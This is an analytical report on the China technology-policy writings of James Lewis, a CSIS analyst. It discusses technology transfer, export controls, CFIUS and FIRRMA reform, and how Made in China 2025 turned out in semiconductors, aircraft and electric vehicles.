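# James Lewis and CSIS on Technology Competition with China and the Control of Technology Transfer

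## Who is James Lewis, and how does Lewis describe the technology rivalry with China?

James Andrew Lewis is an American policy analyst and former diplomat who writes about technology, security and China. For years he directed the technology program of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Much of his work there concerns how China obtains advanced technology and how the United States should respond. Earlier, he worked in government, where he helped write the rules on exporting satellites and encryption.

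David Abshire and Admiral Arleigh Burke founded CSIS in 1962, during the Cold War, to look for ways to keep the United States prominent and prosperous. *Meeting the China Challenge* (2018), a collection by Goodman, Hunter and colleagues that Lewis edited, has a disclaimer at the front saying that CSIS takes no positions of its own. The arguments in Lewis's CSIS papers are therefore those of the people who signed them, not of CSIS.

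Lewis holds a doctorate from the University of Chicago. According to Lawfare's contributor profile, *James Andrew Lewis*, he worked at the State and Commerce Departments, first as a Foreign Service officer and then in the Senior Executive Service, the senior ranks of the civil service. According to *James Lewis*, a profile from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), another Washington think tank, he was a delegate to the Cambodia peace talks and to the talks that created the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement. He co-drafted the agreement's text and directed the first substantial redrafting of the US regulations on arms exports. He also wrote rules that made encryption and reconnaissance satellites easier to sell abroad, though he later wanted export controls on China "reenergized". He led a long-running unofficial dialogue with the China Institutes of Contemporary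 International Relations, a Chinese research institute, according to CSIS's *James Andrew Lewis*. Employers write these biographies and often use promotional words like "groundbreaking".

The contributor notes in the 2018 collection list Lewis's program at CSIS as the Technology Policy Program. By January 2024, when CSIS published his essay in *The Economic And Tech Race*, it had been renamed the Strategic Technologies Program, and Lewis was its director and a senior vice president. CSIS now places the program under its Economic Security and Technology department.

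Lewis no longer runs it. CSIS lists him as a non-resident senior adviser, and *James A. Lewis*, a profile by the British defense institute RUSI, lists both that post and a distinguished fellowship at CEPA. CEPA (2026) announced the fellowship on May 1, 2026, although Kennedy (2026) had already thanked him under that affiliation in a March CSIS report. He still publishes with CSIS, mostly on cyber defense and Korea this year.

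### The policy tools

Technology transfer is the movement of technical goods, designs or skills from one country or firm to another, legally or illegally. Examples include machine sales, joint ventures and stolen blueprints. Governments find it hardest to police the transfer of know-how, the practical skill of making a thing, which no patent fully describes. John Schaus, who wrote the chapter on foreign investment in the 2018 collection, judged that China needed know-how more than any particular product.

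Export controls are rules that require a government license before a company sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments in the country for national security risk. An executive order created it in 1975, and a 1988 law made it permanent. When Schaus wrote, companies filed with CFIUS voluntarily, and a company that cleared review was protected from later examination of the deal.

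The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement from the 1990s through which member states coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods. They coordinate because a US refusal to sell achieves little if a German or Japanese firm fills the order. The agreement may now be losing its main sponsor, the United States. CSIS lists a March 2026 Export Compliance Daily story that cites Lewis, and according to its headline, the head of BIS wants to limit participation.

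### The main papers on China

Most of these dates come from a bibliography, CSIS's *Writings on China and Cyber Espionage since 2015*.

- August 2017: *China and Technology: Tortoise and Hare Again*, a short commentary on research spending
- January 2018: *Meeting the China Challenge*, seven essays by CSIS scholars with an introduction by Lewis
- November 2018: *Technological Competition and China*
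- January 2019: *Comments to the Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, on controls for emerging technologies
- February 2019: *China's Pursuit of Semiconductor Independence*
- September 2019: *Emerging Technologies and Managing the Risk of Tech Transfer to China*
- May 2020: *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China*
- June 2020: *Can Telephones Race?*, on fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks
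- January 2024: *The Long Path to U.S.-China Tech Competition*
- April 2024: *Innovation and Antitrust in Competition with China*

### How Lewis sees the rivalry

Lewis holds that technology gives a country power, mostly by making it rich. In his 2020 paper on 5G, he writes that wealth came from farming two centuries ago and from heavy industry a century ago, and that it now comes from creating knowledge, moving it quickly and turning it into goods and services. The previous generation of mobile networks let smartphones reach the internet, and American firms built an app economy on top of it, at first taking 91 percent of the world's app downloads. Lewis concluded that counting cell towers is a poor way to measure who is ahead, because the money comes from what companies do with the network. Who makes the equipment is a separate question of security.

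Schaus linked wealth to military strength, noting that richer countries tend to be stronger and that armed forces now depend on software and science that private firms develop for consumers. But Lewis does not expect fighting to settle the contest. In his January 2024 essay, he argued that power "does not come from the barrel of a gun" because states with nuclear weapons will be cautious about using force in any competition.

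In the 2018 introduction, Lewis wrote that overtaking the United States is a crucial element of China's strategy, and later that China's strategic goal is to displace the United States. He meant a world arranged to suit the preferences of the Chinese Communist Party, rather than conquest. In that world, Chinese firms would replace foreign suppliers and China would have influence over technical standards. CSIS's *Section 301 Investigation*, testimony from a US trade inquiry, also describes China's goal as overtaking the United States economically and technologically.

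Lewis offered two kinds of evidence in 2018. Senior officials often speak in public of reclaiming China's rightful place, and the state spends heavily to build industries that would replace foreign ones. Both are good evidence of a wish to overtake. Displacement is a stronger claim, because a government can want the largest economy and its own chip industry without wanting to rewrite everyone else's rules. Lewis moves between the two terms without distinguishing them.

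By 2020 he had better support for the stronger version. The bodies that set 5G standards decide by vote, and Lewis reported that Chinese companies came under intense pressure to back Chinese proposals even when these were technically worse. After representatives of the computer maker Lenovo voted for a superior American proposal in 2018, its chairman had to apologize publicly and promise never to repeat it. Such pressure goes beyond competing within a shared institution and is an attempt to manipulate it. It had not worked, though, and most of the executives and experts Lewis interviewed thought Western companies were maintaining their position, while a sizable minority worried.

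Lewis's premise about China's aims was mainstream in Washington. The Strategy Bridge's *Strategic Innovation and Great Power Competition* quotes the Pentagon's National Defense Strategy, which likewise described China as seeking "displacement of the United States" and global preeminence. This agreement adds no independent evidence about Beijing's intentions.

In the same essay, Lewis rejected the idea of a new Cold War for practical reasons. The American and Chinese economies are integrated to a degree that nobody could have imagined for the United States and the Soviet Union, and both are closely tied to Europe, Israel and the rest of Asia. American allies would not go along with a split either. *Are the United States and China in a New Cold War?*, a roundtable in the Texas National Security Review, reports that trade between the two countries grew from $2 billion in 1979 to $636 billion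 in 2017. Lewis described China as "in the liberal world order but not of it".

Lewis ruled out blocking China's growth, or what he called "some kind of Kennan-esque containment", after George Kennan, the diplomat who proposed containing the Soviet Union. He wanted to change China's subsidies, its barriers to foreign firms, and its habit of claiming the allowances made for developing countries while being the world's second-largest economy. He repeated the point to the Commerce Department in January 2019, writing that the goal was "not to defeat or contain China" but to bring its practices into line with international expectations so that trade could continue safely.

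In the 2018 introduction, Lewis argues that China's leaders will not drop a strategy that has worked unless they face outside pressure, which only the United States can organize. The European Union is divided, Germany worries about its exports, and smaller countries have seen China retaliate against others. China canceled purchases from Norway over a Nobel Prize and restricted tourism to South Korea over a missile defense system. Lewis says the United States would need to work with allies over a period of years, using diplomacy, regulation and spending at home. He thinks China would eventually give ground because it needs Western markets and technology.

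Lewis's argument depends mostly on its last step, using access to technology as a bargaining chip. This works only while China needs that access, and Chinese industrial policy aims partly to end that dependence. Lewis recognized this. He told the Commerce Department that China's reliance on advanced Western technology was unlikely to change in the near future, which may well have been right in 2019, but he also expected the negotiations to be slow. If they take longer than China needs to build its own substitutes, the United States will lose its leverage before it reaches a deal. Lewis also worried that Chinese leaders who believe the United States is declining may simply decide to wait.

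Lewis's language has hardened since 2018, when he hoped for "an equitable partnership". In June 2020 he described the larger issue as "an increasingly hostile China in a new kind of nonmilitary competition". When he joined CEPA in May 2026, he named "stopping China's aggressive restructuring of global affairs" among the greatest strategic challenges facing the United States. "Stopping" is a stronger aim than "reshaping", though a line in a press release is weak evidence of a change in doctrine.

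### The tortoise, the hare and "a thousand to one"

Because Lewis worries about waiting, he spends much of his time on American budgets, unlike many who write about Chinese trade practices. If leverage depends on being ahead, the United States has to stay ahead, and he thinks it has been neglecting to do so. He makes this argument in *Tortoise and Hare Again*, which he wrote in August 2017 as the Trump administration was preparing to confront China over trade.

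Lewis welcomed the confrontation but called it half a solution, because complaining about a faster competitor does little to help a country that is falling behind. He wanted reciprocity. Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, had built a data center in Seattle without having to become a junior partner in a joint venture or hand over source code, but American firms in China did not get the same treatment. Still, he called the theft of intellectual property "yesterday's issue". He wrote that China had stolen a great deal, with intense cyber espionage between 2000 and 2016, but that by 2017 it could also innovate for itself. He therefore considered creating new intellectual property more important than keeping existing intellectual property from China.

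Lewis's example of the tortoise was China's commercial airliner. China had announced the project more than a decade earlier, and the early aircraft were abysmal but improved each year, partly through joint ventures with Western manufacturers. American programs, by contrast, go through "fits, starts, and cuts". Lewis did not expect the market to make up for missing public money, because American companies spend heavily on new products and very little on new ideas. He ends the piece by insisting that "Change requires spending."

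Lewis wrote that China had allocated billions of dollars for research and acquisitions in semiconductors, 5G, artificial intelligence and supercomputers, while the United States "grudgingly allocates millions for the same efforts". He said the United States was being outspent "a thousand to one". He gave no source and no figures for either country, and the ratio appears to come only from dividing a billion by a million.

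The thousand-to-one ratio would be badly wrong as a statement about total research spending. Scott Kennedy, in his chapter of *Meeting the China Challenge*, put China's total spending on research and development in 2016 at just over $232 billion. At that ratio, the United States would have spent only about $232 million. The United States was in fact spending more than China. National Science Board figures cited by The Strategy Bridge show China in second place behind the United States in 2015, with 21 percent of the world total. The ratio cannot have become true since then either. To spend a thousand times even the American research total of 2015, China would need more than $200 trillion a year, well above the output of the world economy.

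Lewis was probably talking only about government money for a handful of named technologies. The comparison is still lopsided, because his Chinese side includes acquisitions, and buying a foreign chip company is not research. It is also hard to say what the Chinese state "allocates", because, as Kennedy explained, direct government funding matters less than the pressure the state puts on banks, companies and institutes to spend their own money in priority sectors. Some ratio in China's favor is plausible for particular fields, but a thousand to one is rhetoric.

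Lewis could have made a much better argument from the trend in China's research spending. Adam Segal, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told Congress in December 2017 that this spending had grown by 20 percent a year since 1999 (Segal, 2017). At that rate, it doubles in less than four years, which is a problem even if the United States has not already lost the race.

Five months later, Lewis reused several passages of the commentary in his introduction to the CSIS collection, including the complaint that American patents, publications and science degrees were flat or falling, but he left out the ratio. He instead compared at least $850 billion of American spending in Afghanistan over 15 years with the "billions" that China had put into science and technology. Because this compares war spending with research spending, it illustrates priorities but does not show which country spends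 more on research.

By 2020 Lewis had also rejected the racing metaphor. In *Can Telephones Race?* he objected that talk of a race obscures that companies, not governments, are the main competitors, and he insisted that the United States was not losing in 5G. American and Japanese firms made the chips and software inside everyone's network equipment, including that of Huawei, the Chinese market leader. He did not find it credible that the American technology sector would be squeezed out of markets it led. This seems to conflict with his 2017 warning that heroic entrepreneurs would not save the country. The two can be reconciled if the 2017 warning is about basic research, where companies underinvest, and the 2020 argument is about products, where they do not. Lewis's alarm is best read as concern about the next generation of technology.

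### How much separation?

Lewis's premises put him in a middle position in the debate over decoupling, the separation of the two countries' economies or technology industries. The foreword to Bateman's *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* (2022) complains that nearly everyone in Washington favors some separation, but not so much that it hurts American interests, and that almost no one will say whether that means cutting 15 percent of technology ties or 85. In September 2019 Lewis recommended an "incremental and flexible" approach and argued that openness makes the United States stronger. This gives a direction and a test, which is harm to the US economy, but no figure for how much to separate.

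The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, goes further than Lewis. It argued in August 2023 that the United States must both speed itself up and slow China down, or it will probably lose the industries that matter most for security. ITIF's *China's Tech Challenge* collects this and similar pieces. Lewis agrees that the United States must speed up, but in 2018 he described a slower China as the result of a failed U.S. policy, not as a goal. He wrote that a purely defensive strategy "will only slow China's progress on its current nationalist path, not change it".

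Bryan Burack of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, attacks the openness that Lewis values. In his contribution to the Pell Center's *The Project on U.S.–China Technology Competition*, Burack contends that US policy gives China preferential access to American technology exports and research institutions, and that the Communist Party uses this access to modernize its military and wage economic warfare. Neither ITIF nor Burack calls here for a complete break, but if Burack is right, the ties that Lewis would manage carefully are a large part of the danger.

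Michael Auslin of the Hoover Institution warned in the *New Cold War* roundtable that a Cold War mindset "overstates the threat China poses" and distracts Washington from finding a suitable strategy. This criticism applies only partly to Lewis, who rejected the Cold War model himself but kept the premise that China is out to displace the United States. A government that believes this will find it hard to keep to incremental measures. Danzig and Laskai make a similar point in *Symbiosis and Strife*, that the United States had a clear view of the Soviet Union but has no equally clear view of China that would make a broad disconnection desirable.

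The Atlantic's *Chinese Tech Isn't the Enemy* (2018) accepts that American openness inadvertently helped the Chinese military, but argues that cutting off technology cooperation in general would hurt the United States more than China. It recommends protecting a few key technologies and punishing illegal conduct instead. Lewis held a similar position in 2018 and 2019, but he had more confidence in what American pressure could achieve and was more willing to use access to technology to apply it.

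## How does Lewis say China acquires technology, and what did Made in China 2025 achieve?

Lewis gave a full account of how China gets technology in testimony he wrote for the US Trade Representative in September 2017. Morrison records in *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property* that the Trade Representative had opened an investigation of Chinese practices in August 2017, under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, and reported on it in March 2018. CSIS did not publish Lewis's testimony until April 2020, so readers may mistake it for a later statement of his views.

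In the testimony, Lewis says China lets foreign companies sell there on conditions, such as forming a joint venture with a Chinese partner or producing inside the country. The foreign company makes money and, in the process, teaches its partner how to build the product. The state then, he says, subsidizes a Chinese company in the same industry, a "national champion", and keeps much of the home market for it through security rules, procurement mandates and other barriers. The subsidies and protected market let the champion undercut unsubsidized competitors abroad. Lewis considers Huawei the best example. He also reports a senior Chinese official's remark that Baidu, the Chinese search company, would not exist if China had not blocked Google.

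Lewis called this mix of markets, state direction, subsidy and protection a managed economy. He granted that other Asian countries had built industries in a similar way. But they usually aligned their policies with international norms within a few decades, and he saw no sign that China would.

### Aircraft

Lewis's main example is airliners. China's Soviet-supplied factories made shoddy aircraft, and when China opened its market, Western manufacturers rushed to sell it better ones. In return, China required coproduction, in which Chinese companies made parts for Western airliners or helped assemble them. According to the testimony that CSIS published, over 20 years this taught Chinese workers to hold machining tolerances, weld properly and assemble components carefully. Lewis's evidence is the improvement in Chinese planes, from the Y-12 utility aircraft of the 1980s to the later Y-12F and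 the ARJ21 regional jet. He expected China to subsidize sales next, press its airlines to buy Chinese planes, and put up barriers to foreign ones.

He didn't think the West could realistically have refused. The investment earned Western countries a lot of money, other countries that made aircraft would have gone ahead without the United States, and governments in the 1980s and 1990s assumed that trade would make China less hostile.

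Kennedy (2026), in *The Power of Innovation*, is much less impressed by coproduction. McDonnell-Douglas, China's American partner in the 1980s and 1990s, sold the country several planes, but Kennedy writes that the joint production "went nowhere". He adds that Western aviation firms have shared far less technology than firms in other industries. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, a May 2025 study for the US Chamber of Commerce, supports him on the second point, reporting that Airbus mostly does final assembly and completion work in China and that Boeing does even less there.

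The two accounts can be partly reconciled because coproduction covered only part of what goes into an aircraft. The skills Lewis lists are for making parts and joining them into an airframe. For the C919, China's single-aisle airliner, Kennedy cites a Rhodium count in which foreign suppliers provide 57 percent of the airframe, 72 percent of the avionics and 83 percent of the power systems. So China does best on the airframe, where its workers had practice. A jet engine depends on thousands of patents and on what engineers have learned over decades, such as how blade metal behaves at high temperature and altitude. Western firms kept that knowledge to themselves. Lewis was probably right that coproduction taught China some skills, but he made them sound like most of what an aircraft industry needs.

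High-speed trains fit Lewis's account better. From 2004 to 2006, China invited Kawasaki, Bombardier, Alstom and Siemens to bid for contracts on condition that they work with Chinese manufacturers. Rhodium Group reports that domestic manufacturers had about 85 percent of the Chinese market by 2009. Rhodium says aircraft makers were more cautious because of export controls and their business with Western defense agencies.

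### Semiconductors

The second case in the testimony is semiconductors, which China has tried to make for itself since the 1970s. Its early industry used Soviet technology and lagged Western firms by several generations. Lewis emphasized acquisitions more than coproduction in this case. Companies linked to the Chinese government and backed by a multibillion-dollar state fund had tried to buy Western chip firms. CFIUS had blocked most of the attempts, but Lewis expected more because China's political goal of ending its dependence on foreigners had not changed. He thought that without that goal, China would have become part of the production network around the Pacific.

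Foreign chipmakers also built factories in China, but a foreign factory can reduce a country's imports without its companies learning much. Kennedy found that joint ventures left Chinese partners dependent on the foreign firms and transferred very little technology. South Korean companies own around 62 percent of China's memory chip production, according to Rhodium Group, while foreign makers of logic chips, the kind that process data, keep their most advanced production elsewhere. Lewis gave figures consistent with this in CSIS's *China's Pursuit of Semiconductor Independence*, from February 2019. He wrote that only 16 percent of the chips used in China were made there, and that Chinese firms made only half of those.

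### Why Lewis ranked investment above theft

Lewis told the Trade Representative that foreign direct investment had been China's largest source of technology transfer, ahead of theft. He offered no measurement of either. He argued that a stolen design is worth little to someone who lacks the skill to use it. China could steal "$600 billion" of intellectual property, he wrote, and gain much less if it could not turn the designs into products that sell. Until recently, China had been unable to do this with much of the advanced technology it obtained through espionage.

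Ballpoint pens illustrate the problem. Kennedy recounts that in 2015 China's premier complained that the country still imported the tips from Switzerland and Japan, and the government gave Chinese producers more than $20 million to develop their own. A state-owned steelmaker announced success two years later. But in 2023 imports were still growing, and most Chinese firms in the supply chain still used foreign tips. Pen technology is well known, but China lacked the high-precision machining needed to make a successful product.

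Lewis's reasoning also explains why he called most estimates of losses from Chinese hacking unreliable. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) cites an independent commission that put the annual American loss from intellectual property theft at more than $300 billion, with China responsible for 50 to 80 percent of the theft. Even an accurate figure for the victim's loss would not measure what the thief gained.

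Some cases are hard to place in the ranking because investment can lead to theft, or at least to accusations of it. Engineers who had worked at Siemens's medical imaging plant in China founded United Imaging, now the country's leading maker of such equipment. Rhodium Group reports that Siemens sued in Chinese courts for theft of intellectual property and lost.

Lewis's testimony also gives a reason not to play down theft. He wrote that stolen data would become more valuable as China acquired know-how through coproduction and education.

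### Espionage and the 2015 agreement

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed to curb state-backed hacking of intellectual property for commercial purposes. Two years later Lewis, who had dismissed such theft as "yesterday's issue", testified that China "appears to be living up to its commitments". He thought China complied because American officials had worded the agreement to let other espionage continue, and because it suited Xi, who wanted to stop army units from hacking on the side for extra income and to bring intelligence under central control. Lewis expected the agreement to leave China with a more effective intelligence service.

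In July 2018 Lewis still thought much the same. Mitchell (2018), in *CSIS' Lewis*, quotes him as saying "Most people think it's holding", but also warning that the trade war could break it. His tone about theft in general had already sharpened. In *How Much Have the Chinese Actually Taken?*, published that year, he called it a "constant drain" and said that pushing back was long overdue.

In 2023, Lewis gave a different account of the agreement, writing in CSIS's *Rethinking Technology Transfer Policy toward China* that it "lasted only a few months" before China ignored it. By that account, the September 2015 agreement would have ended in early 2016, well before the testimony and more than two years before the interview. Lewis may have learned later of hacking that nobody had detected at the time, but the paper cites no such discovery.

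The other evidence mostly supports Lewis's earlier view. An opinion piece in The Hill reports that hacking for restaurant recipes, traditional car designs and general manufacturing fell to near zero and stayed there through 2017, until trade tensions changed China's calculations. The illicit acquisition of commercial technology with defense uses continued. Segal's *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?* likewise describes a downturn after the agreement and later evidence that Beijing had adapted its methods. Defense One (2018) reported in July that US counterintelligence officials expected China to remain a threat to American proprietary technology.

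These reports are more consistent with a partial drop in hacking that lasted about two years than with full compliance or compliance that collapsed within months. However, the fall in detected hacking may overstate the actual fall, because the more effective intelligence service that Lewis predicted in 2017 would also get caught less often.

Theft is also much more central to the 2023 paper as a whole. Lewis calls it a key problem that export controls fail to address, and he wants to stop China from profiting from it. He still describes foreign investment and joint ventures as "a leading source" of technology transfer, but he now stresses that the joint ventures are often coerced and groups them with China's illicit methods. Part of the change, then, is that he counts more practices as misconduct.

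In 2017, for example, Lewis wrote of airliner coproduction that "Much of this transfer did not involve IP theft." In 2023 he repeated this account in nearly the same words, but elsewhere in the paper he listed aircraft among the industries China had built through a mix of subsidies, espionage and theft, without giving new evidence about aircraft. The best defense of this shift is his earlier point that stolen designs become more valuable as skills improve. But he was still asking governments to commission research on the losses, so he still lacked the reliable figures he had been missing in 2017.

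### What Made in China 2025 set out to do

In 2015 China announced Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan for a manufacturing sector that its leaders considered "large but not strong". The plan covered ten sectors, including information technology, robotics, aerospace, ships, trains, electric vehicles and medicine. It called for China to supply 70 percent of its own core components and key materials by 2025. A companion roadmap, usually called the Green Book, contained more than 250 targets. The government has called the roadmap non-binding, but a vice premier endorsed it, and most analysts treat it as semi-official.

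Kennedy's chapter on industrial policy in the January 2018 collection by Goodman and colleagues presents Made in China 2025 as one part of a larger effort under Xi. It lists targets for Chinese firms' share of their home market by 2025, including 80 percent in electric vehicles and 70 percent in industrial robots. Kennedy thought Beijing now coordinated policy centrally, where it had once let local governments experiment, and could disguise state support as ordinary business lending, which made the support harder to challenge under trade rules. He judged that Chinese industrial policy had so far been "good enough", but that it had also produced heavy debt, excess capacity and research that led nowhere. He expected bigger mistakes as China approached the technological frontier.

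In his 2019 semiconductor paper for CSIS, Lewis called Made in China 2025 "something of a hobgoblin for policy-makers" and argued that "what counts is not the plan but the money". For chips, that was $118 billion over five years, about half of it from provincial and city governments. This is roughly $24 billion a year, less than twice what Intel alone was spending on research and development, though the comparison is loose because investment in an industry also has to pay for factories.

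Lewis doubted that Made in China 2025 would end China's dependence on foreign chips. China had spent billions on chips in earlier decades with little success, and he thought the main problem was a lack of experience and know-how rather than a lack of access to equipment. He expected China to keep importing chips for many years, and thought a purely national industry would remain inferior to one that drew on the whole world.

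### How the plan turned out

Three later studies measure the results against different standards. In *Made in China 2025*, a staff report for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian (2025) compared outcomes with the original 2015 targets for market share, domestic sourcing and new products. They concluded that China had broadly met its goals in about half of the sectors.

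Rhodium Group also compared results in each sector with the plan's targets, but it considered the targets somewhat arbitrary, so it also looked at what Chinese companies had achieved regardless of them. It asked whether China had become less dependent on imports and foreign firms, and whether Chinese companies had become globally competitive and technologically advanced. It examined at least two or three products in each sub-sector and also used interviews and a survey of US Chamber members. Those members compete with subsidized Chinese firms and have an interest in complaining about them, so the trade data deserve more weight than the survey. China did best at replacing imports, often because foreign companies moved production there, and less well at replacing the foreign companies.

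Kennedy drew on eight years of research, including anonymous interviews in China and elsewhere. He sorted industries by whether China had succeeded and whether its efforts had disrupted the global industry. He classified aircraft as a "conforming failure" and advanced semiconductors as a "disruptive failure".

The table gives the main chip and aircraft targets as Blaugher and colleagues assessed them.

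| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Chinese suppliers meet half of domestic chip demand by 2020 | 16.6 percent in 2020 |
| Chinese suppliers meet half of domestic demand for chipmaking equipment by 2020 | 16 percent in late 2024 |
| More than 14 percent of the global chip market by 2020 | 11 percent of global value added in 2022 |
| Deliver a 150-seat airliner by 2020 | First delivery two to three years late |
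| Deliver a 280-seat airliner by 2025 | Still in detailed design |
| 10 percent of the home market for large airliners by 2025 | 7 percent |
| Bring a Chinese engine for the C919 to market by 2025 | Still in trials |

Sources differ on Made in China 2025's targets for self-sufficiency in chips. Lewis gave them as 40 percent by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. Blaugher and colleagues took theirs from a forecast in the Green Book, while Rhodium Group says the plan had no explicit self-sufficiency target for chips. China missed both sets of targets. Blaugher and colleagues expected Chinese manufacturers to supply only about 30 percent of the country's chips by the end of 2025, after more than $150 billion of state-led investment.

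Lewis's forecast of continued dependence therefore held, and his emphasis on know-how also seems right. According to Kennedy, only 20 to 40 percent of the chips on a wafer reportedly work at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, compared with 90 percent at the Taiwanese leader TSMC. But Lewis was too quick to discount equipment. After the United States and its allies restricted sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines, SMIC could not make up for the lack of them with experience alone.

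China failed to catch up in the most advanced chips, but Blaugher and colleagues found that its share of world capacity for older logic chips rose from 19 percent in 2015 to 33 percent in 2023. One Taiwanese manufacturer, Powerchip, is moving into other products because of Chinese competition. Lewis had warned in 2017 and 2019 that subsidized expansion would squeeze foreign producers, and it has begun to do so in the market for less advanced chips.

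In aircraft, the 7 percent market share overstates how close the plan came to success. It comes from the 13 C919s that COMAC, the state-owned manufacturer, delivered in 2024. On that basis, about six more planes would have met the target, but they would still have used foreign engines. By the end of 2024, COMAC had delivered 16 C919s in total, fewer than Boeing or Airbus builds in a month.

Lewis correctly foresaw how China would support the C919 at home. COMAC reports more than a thousand orders, which Rhodium Group describes as heavily subsidized and discounted, and people in the industry told Kennedy that Chinese airlines would prefer Boeing and Airbus planes. Exports, the last step in Lewis's sequence, have barely begun. Only Chinese-owned airlines have confirmed orders for the C919, and European regulators say they cannot certify it before 2028. The smaller ARJ21, now called the C909,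 has a few foreign customers, including Lao Airlines and VietJet Air.

Rhodium still thinks COMAC has the momentum to become a leading supplier within China in the long run. Kennedy is more doubtful, and his argument about how firms learn is better. Carmakers improve by building and selling tens of millions of vehicles a year and fixing what goes wrong. Aircraft makers have fewer chances to learn this way because the world buys only a few thousand airliners a year, and a manufacturer might not recover from a serious crash.

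Lewis's advice not to take the plan too seriously looks worst in electric vehicles. China reached its target of three million domestic sales in 2021, four years early. BYD, its largest electric vehicle maker, sold 69,222 electric and hybrid vehicles in 2015 and 4,272,145 in 2024. Blaugher and colleagues credit a combination of support for manufacturers, incentives for buyers, and a rule from 2015 to 2019 that tied subsidies to Chinese-made batteries. By Kennedy's count, government support fell from 42.4 to 11.4 percent of the value of electric vehicle sales as the industry grew.

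Lewis also suggested in 2019 that innovation might slow or reverse as Xi tightened political control. That has not happened by the usual measures of research. China's share of the world's top scientific publications rose by an average of 18 percentage points between 2015 and 2023, and its share of patents grew in most industries. However, Rhodium Group found that growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, had stagnated over the decade.

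## What rules did Lewis propose for Chinese investment and technology exports?

Lewis ranked investment above theft as a source of China's technology, so he cared most about the rules on who could buy into an American company and what the company could share with a partner. In 2017, CFIUS could review a foreign investment only if it gave the investor control, and export controls covered products and technologies mature enough to appear on a list. A Chinese fund could buy a tenth of a Silicon Valley start-up, take a board seat and learn what its engineers were working on, and the government usually could not intervene.

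In a Defense Department study, *China's Technology Transfer Strategy*, Brown and Singh (2018) counted 1,201 venture financings of American companies between January 2010 and October 2017 in which Chinese investors took part. About a third were at the earliest stage, when a company may have little more than an idea. Deals with Chinese participants peaked in 2015, when they were worth $11.5 billion, or 16 percent of all venture investment in technology that year.

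The 16 percent figure that became famous in Washington is easy to misread because it counts all the money in any financing that a Chinese investor joined, including money from Americans. Brown and Singh put the Chinese contribution in 2015 at $3 billion to $4 billion, about 5 percent of the total. The value of the deals fell by almost half in 2016. The 16 percent figure is still useful if the concern is access, because a small investor with a board seat may learn as much as a large one.

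### The two laws of 2018

In 2016, Senator John Cornyn of Texas asked his staff to look for gaps in CFIUS's powers. David Hanke, who did much of the drafting that followed, described their findings in his *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2021). The first gap was minority stakes in start-ups. The second was joint ventures in China, through which an American company could teach a partner to make something without selling any part of itself.

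The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), passed in August 2018, lets CFIUS review a foreign investor's minority stake in an American company that works with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. This applies only if the stake also gives the investor access to technical information that is not public, a seat or observer's place on the board, or a part in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data. FIRRMA also lengthened the first stage of review from 30 to 45 days and required a short filing for some deals, where filing had been voluntary.

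Cornyn's bill would have let CFIUS review joint ventures only when an American company transferred both intellectual property and know-how for a critical technology. Companies with large operations in China opposed even this, and Congress dropped it. Congress left these transfers to the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which it enacted in the same defense bill. ECRA gave export controls a permanent legal basis and required the Commerce Department to lead other agencies in identifying and controlling "emerging and foundational" technologies essential to national security. Emerging technologies were new ones being developed by start-ups and other small firms. Foundational technologies were mature ones, such as older generations of semiconductors, that Commerce had stopped controlling closely but whose know-how still mattered.

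Hanke's testimony also describes a late change to the bill. The Senate's version would have let CFIUS decide which additional technologies were critical, but after a burst of lobbying, House negotiators gave that decision to Commerce. CFIUS's new power over stakes in technology start-ups therefore depended on controls that BIS had not yet written.

### Lewis's advice to BIS

In November 2018, BIS asked the public how it should define emerging technologies, offering 14 broad categories such as artificial intelligence and biotechnology as examples. Lewis responded in comments that CSIS published in January 2019. He noted that FIRRMA was written on the assumption that stronger export controls would support it, and he doubted that the existing system could do so.

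Lewis wanted officials to ask whether the United States wished China to have a technology, and whether trying to stop the transfer would do more harm than good to America's own abilities. He thought the questions officials had used to set controls during the Cold War were now the wrong ones. Those were how advanced a technology was, how close the Soviet Union was to having it, and whether other countries already sold it. Research had since become international, and commercial companies were producing most of the inventions that would matter to armed forces. He thought such inventions were "dual-use" only in the sense that cloth and steel are.

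Lewis would have kept fundamental research free of controls. A 1985 Reagan administration directive, NSDD-189, exempted it, and the George W. Bush and Obama administrations each reviewed the exemption and kept it. Lewis argued that American science gained more from openness than it lost. He considered much of artificial intelligence and quantum technology covered by the exemption because, in 2019, they resembled basic research and many of the algorithms were already public. That argument would weaken as either field moved from published mathematics to proprietary products.

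He divided all other technologies by whether anyone could write a sensible limit for them. An ordinary export control names an item and the performance level above which a seller needs a license. Lewis thought this would work for hypersonic technologies, whose military use is plain, and for items already under international control. It would work badly for technologies still changing quickly, because the limit might be obsolete soon after BIS published it.

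For those he proposed a catch-all control, which depends on who will use an item and for what. Suppose an American company sells machine-learning software that appears on no control list. Under Lewis's proposal, the company would need a license to sell it to a laboratory tied to the Chinese military, but not to an ordinary retailer. He wanted the control to name China because he thought that no other opponent could exploit the technology and that a general rule would burden trade with everyone else.

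Lewis admitted that catch-all controls tend to cover too much and can "kill industries without hampering opponents". He proposed starting narrowly and applying the control only to listed uses and to listed buyers connected with the Chinese military and security services. This makes the proposal much safer for American business, but it also makes the control depend almost entirely on the list. An unlisted buyer that misstates its purpose gets the technology. Lewis accepted some leakage. Establishing a Chinese buyer's background is the hardest part of the scheme, but he mentioned the difficulty only in a parenthesis.

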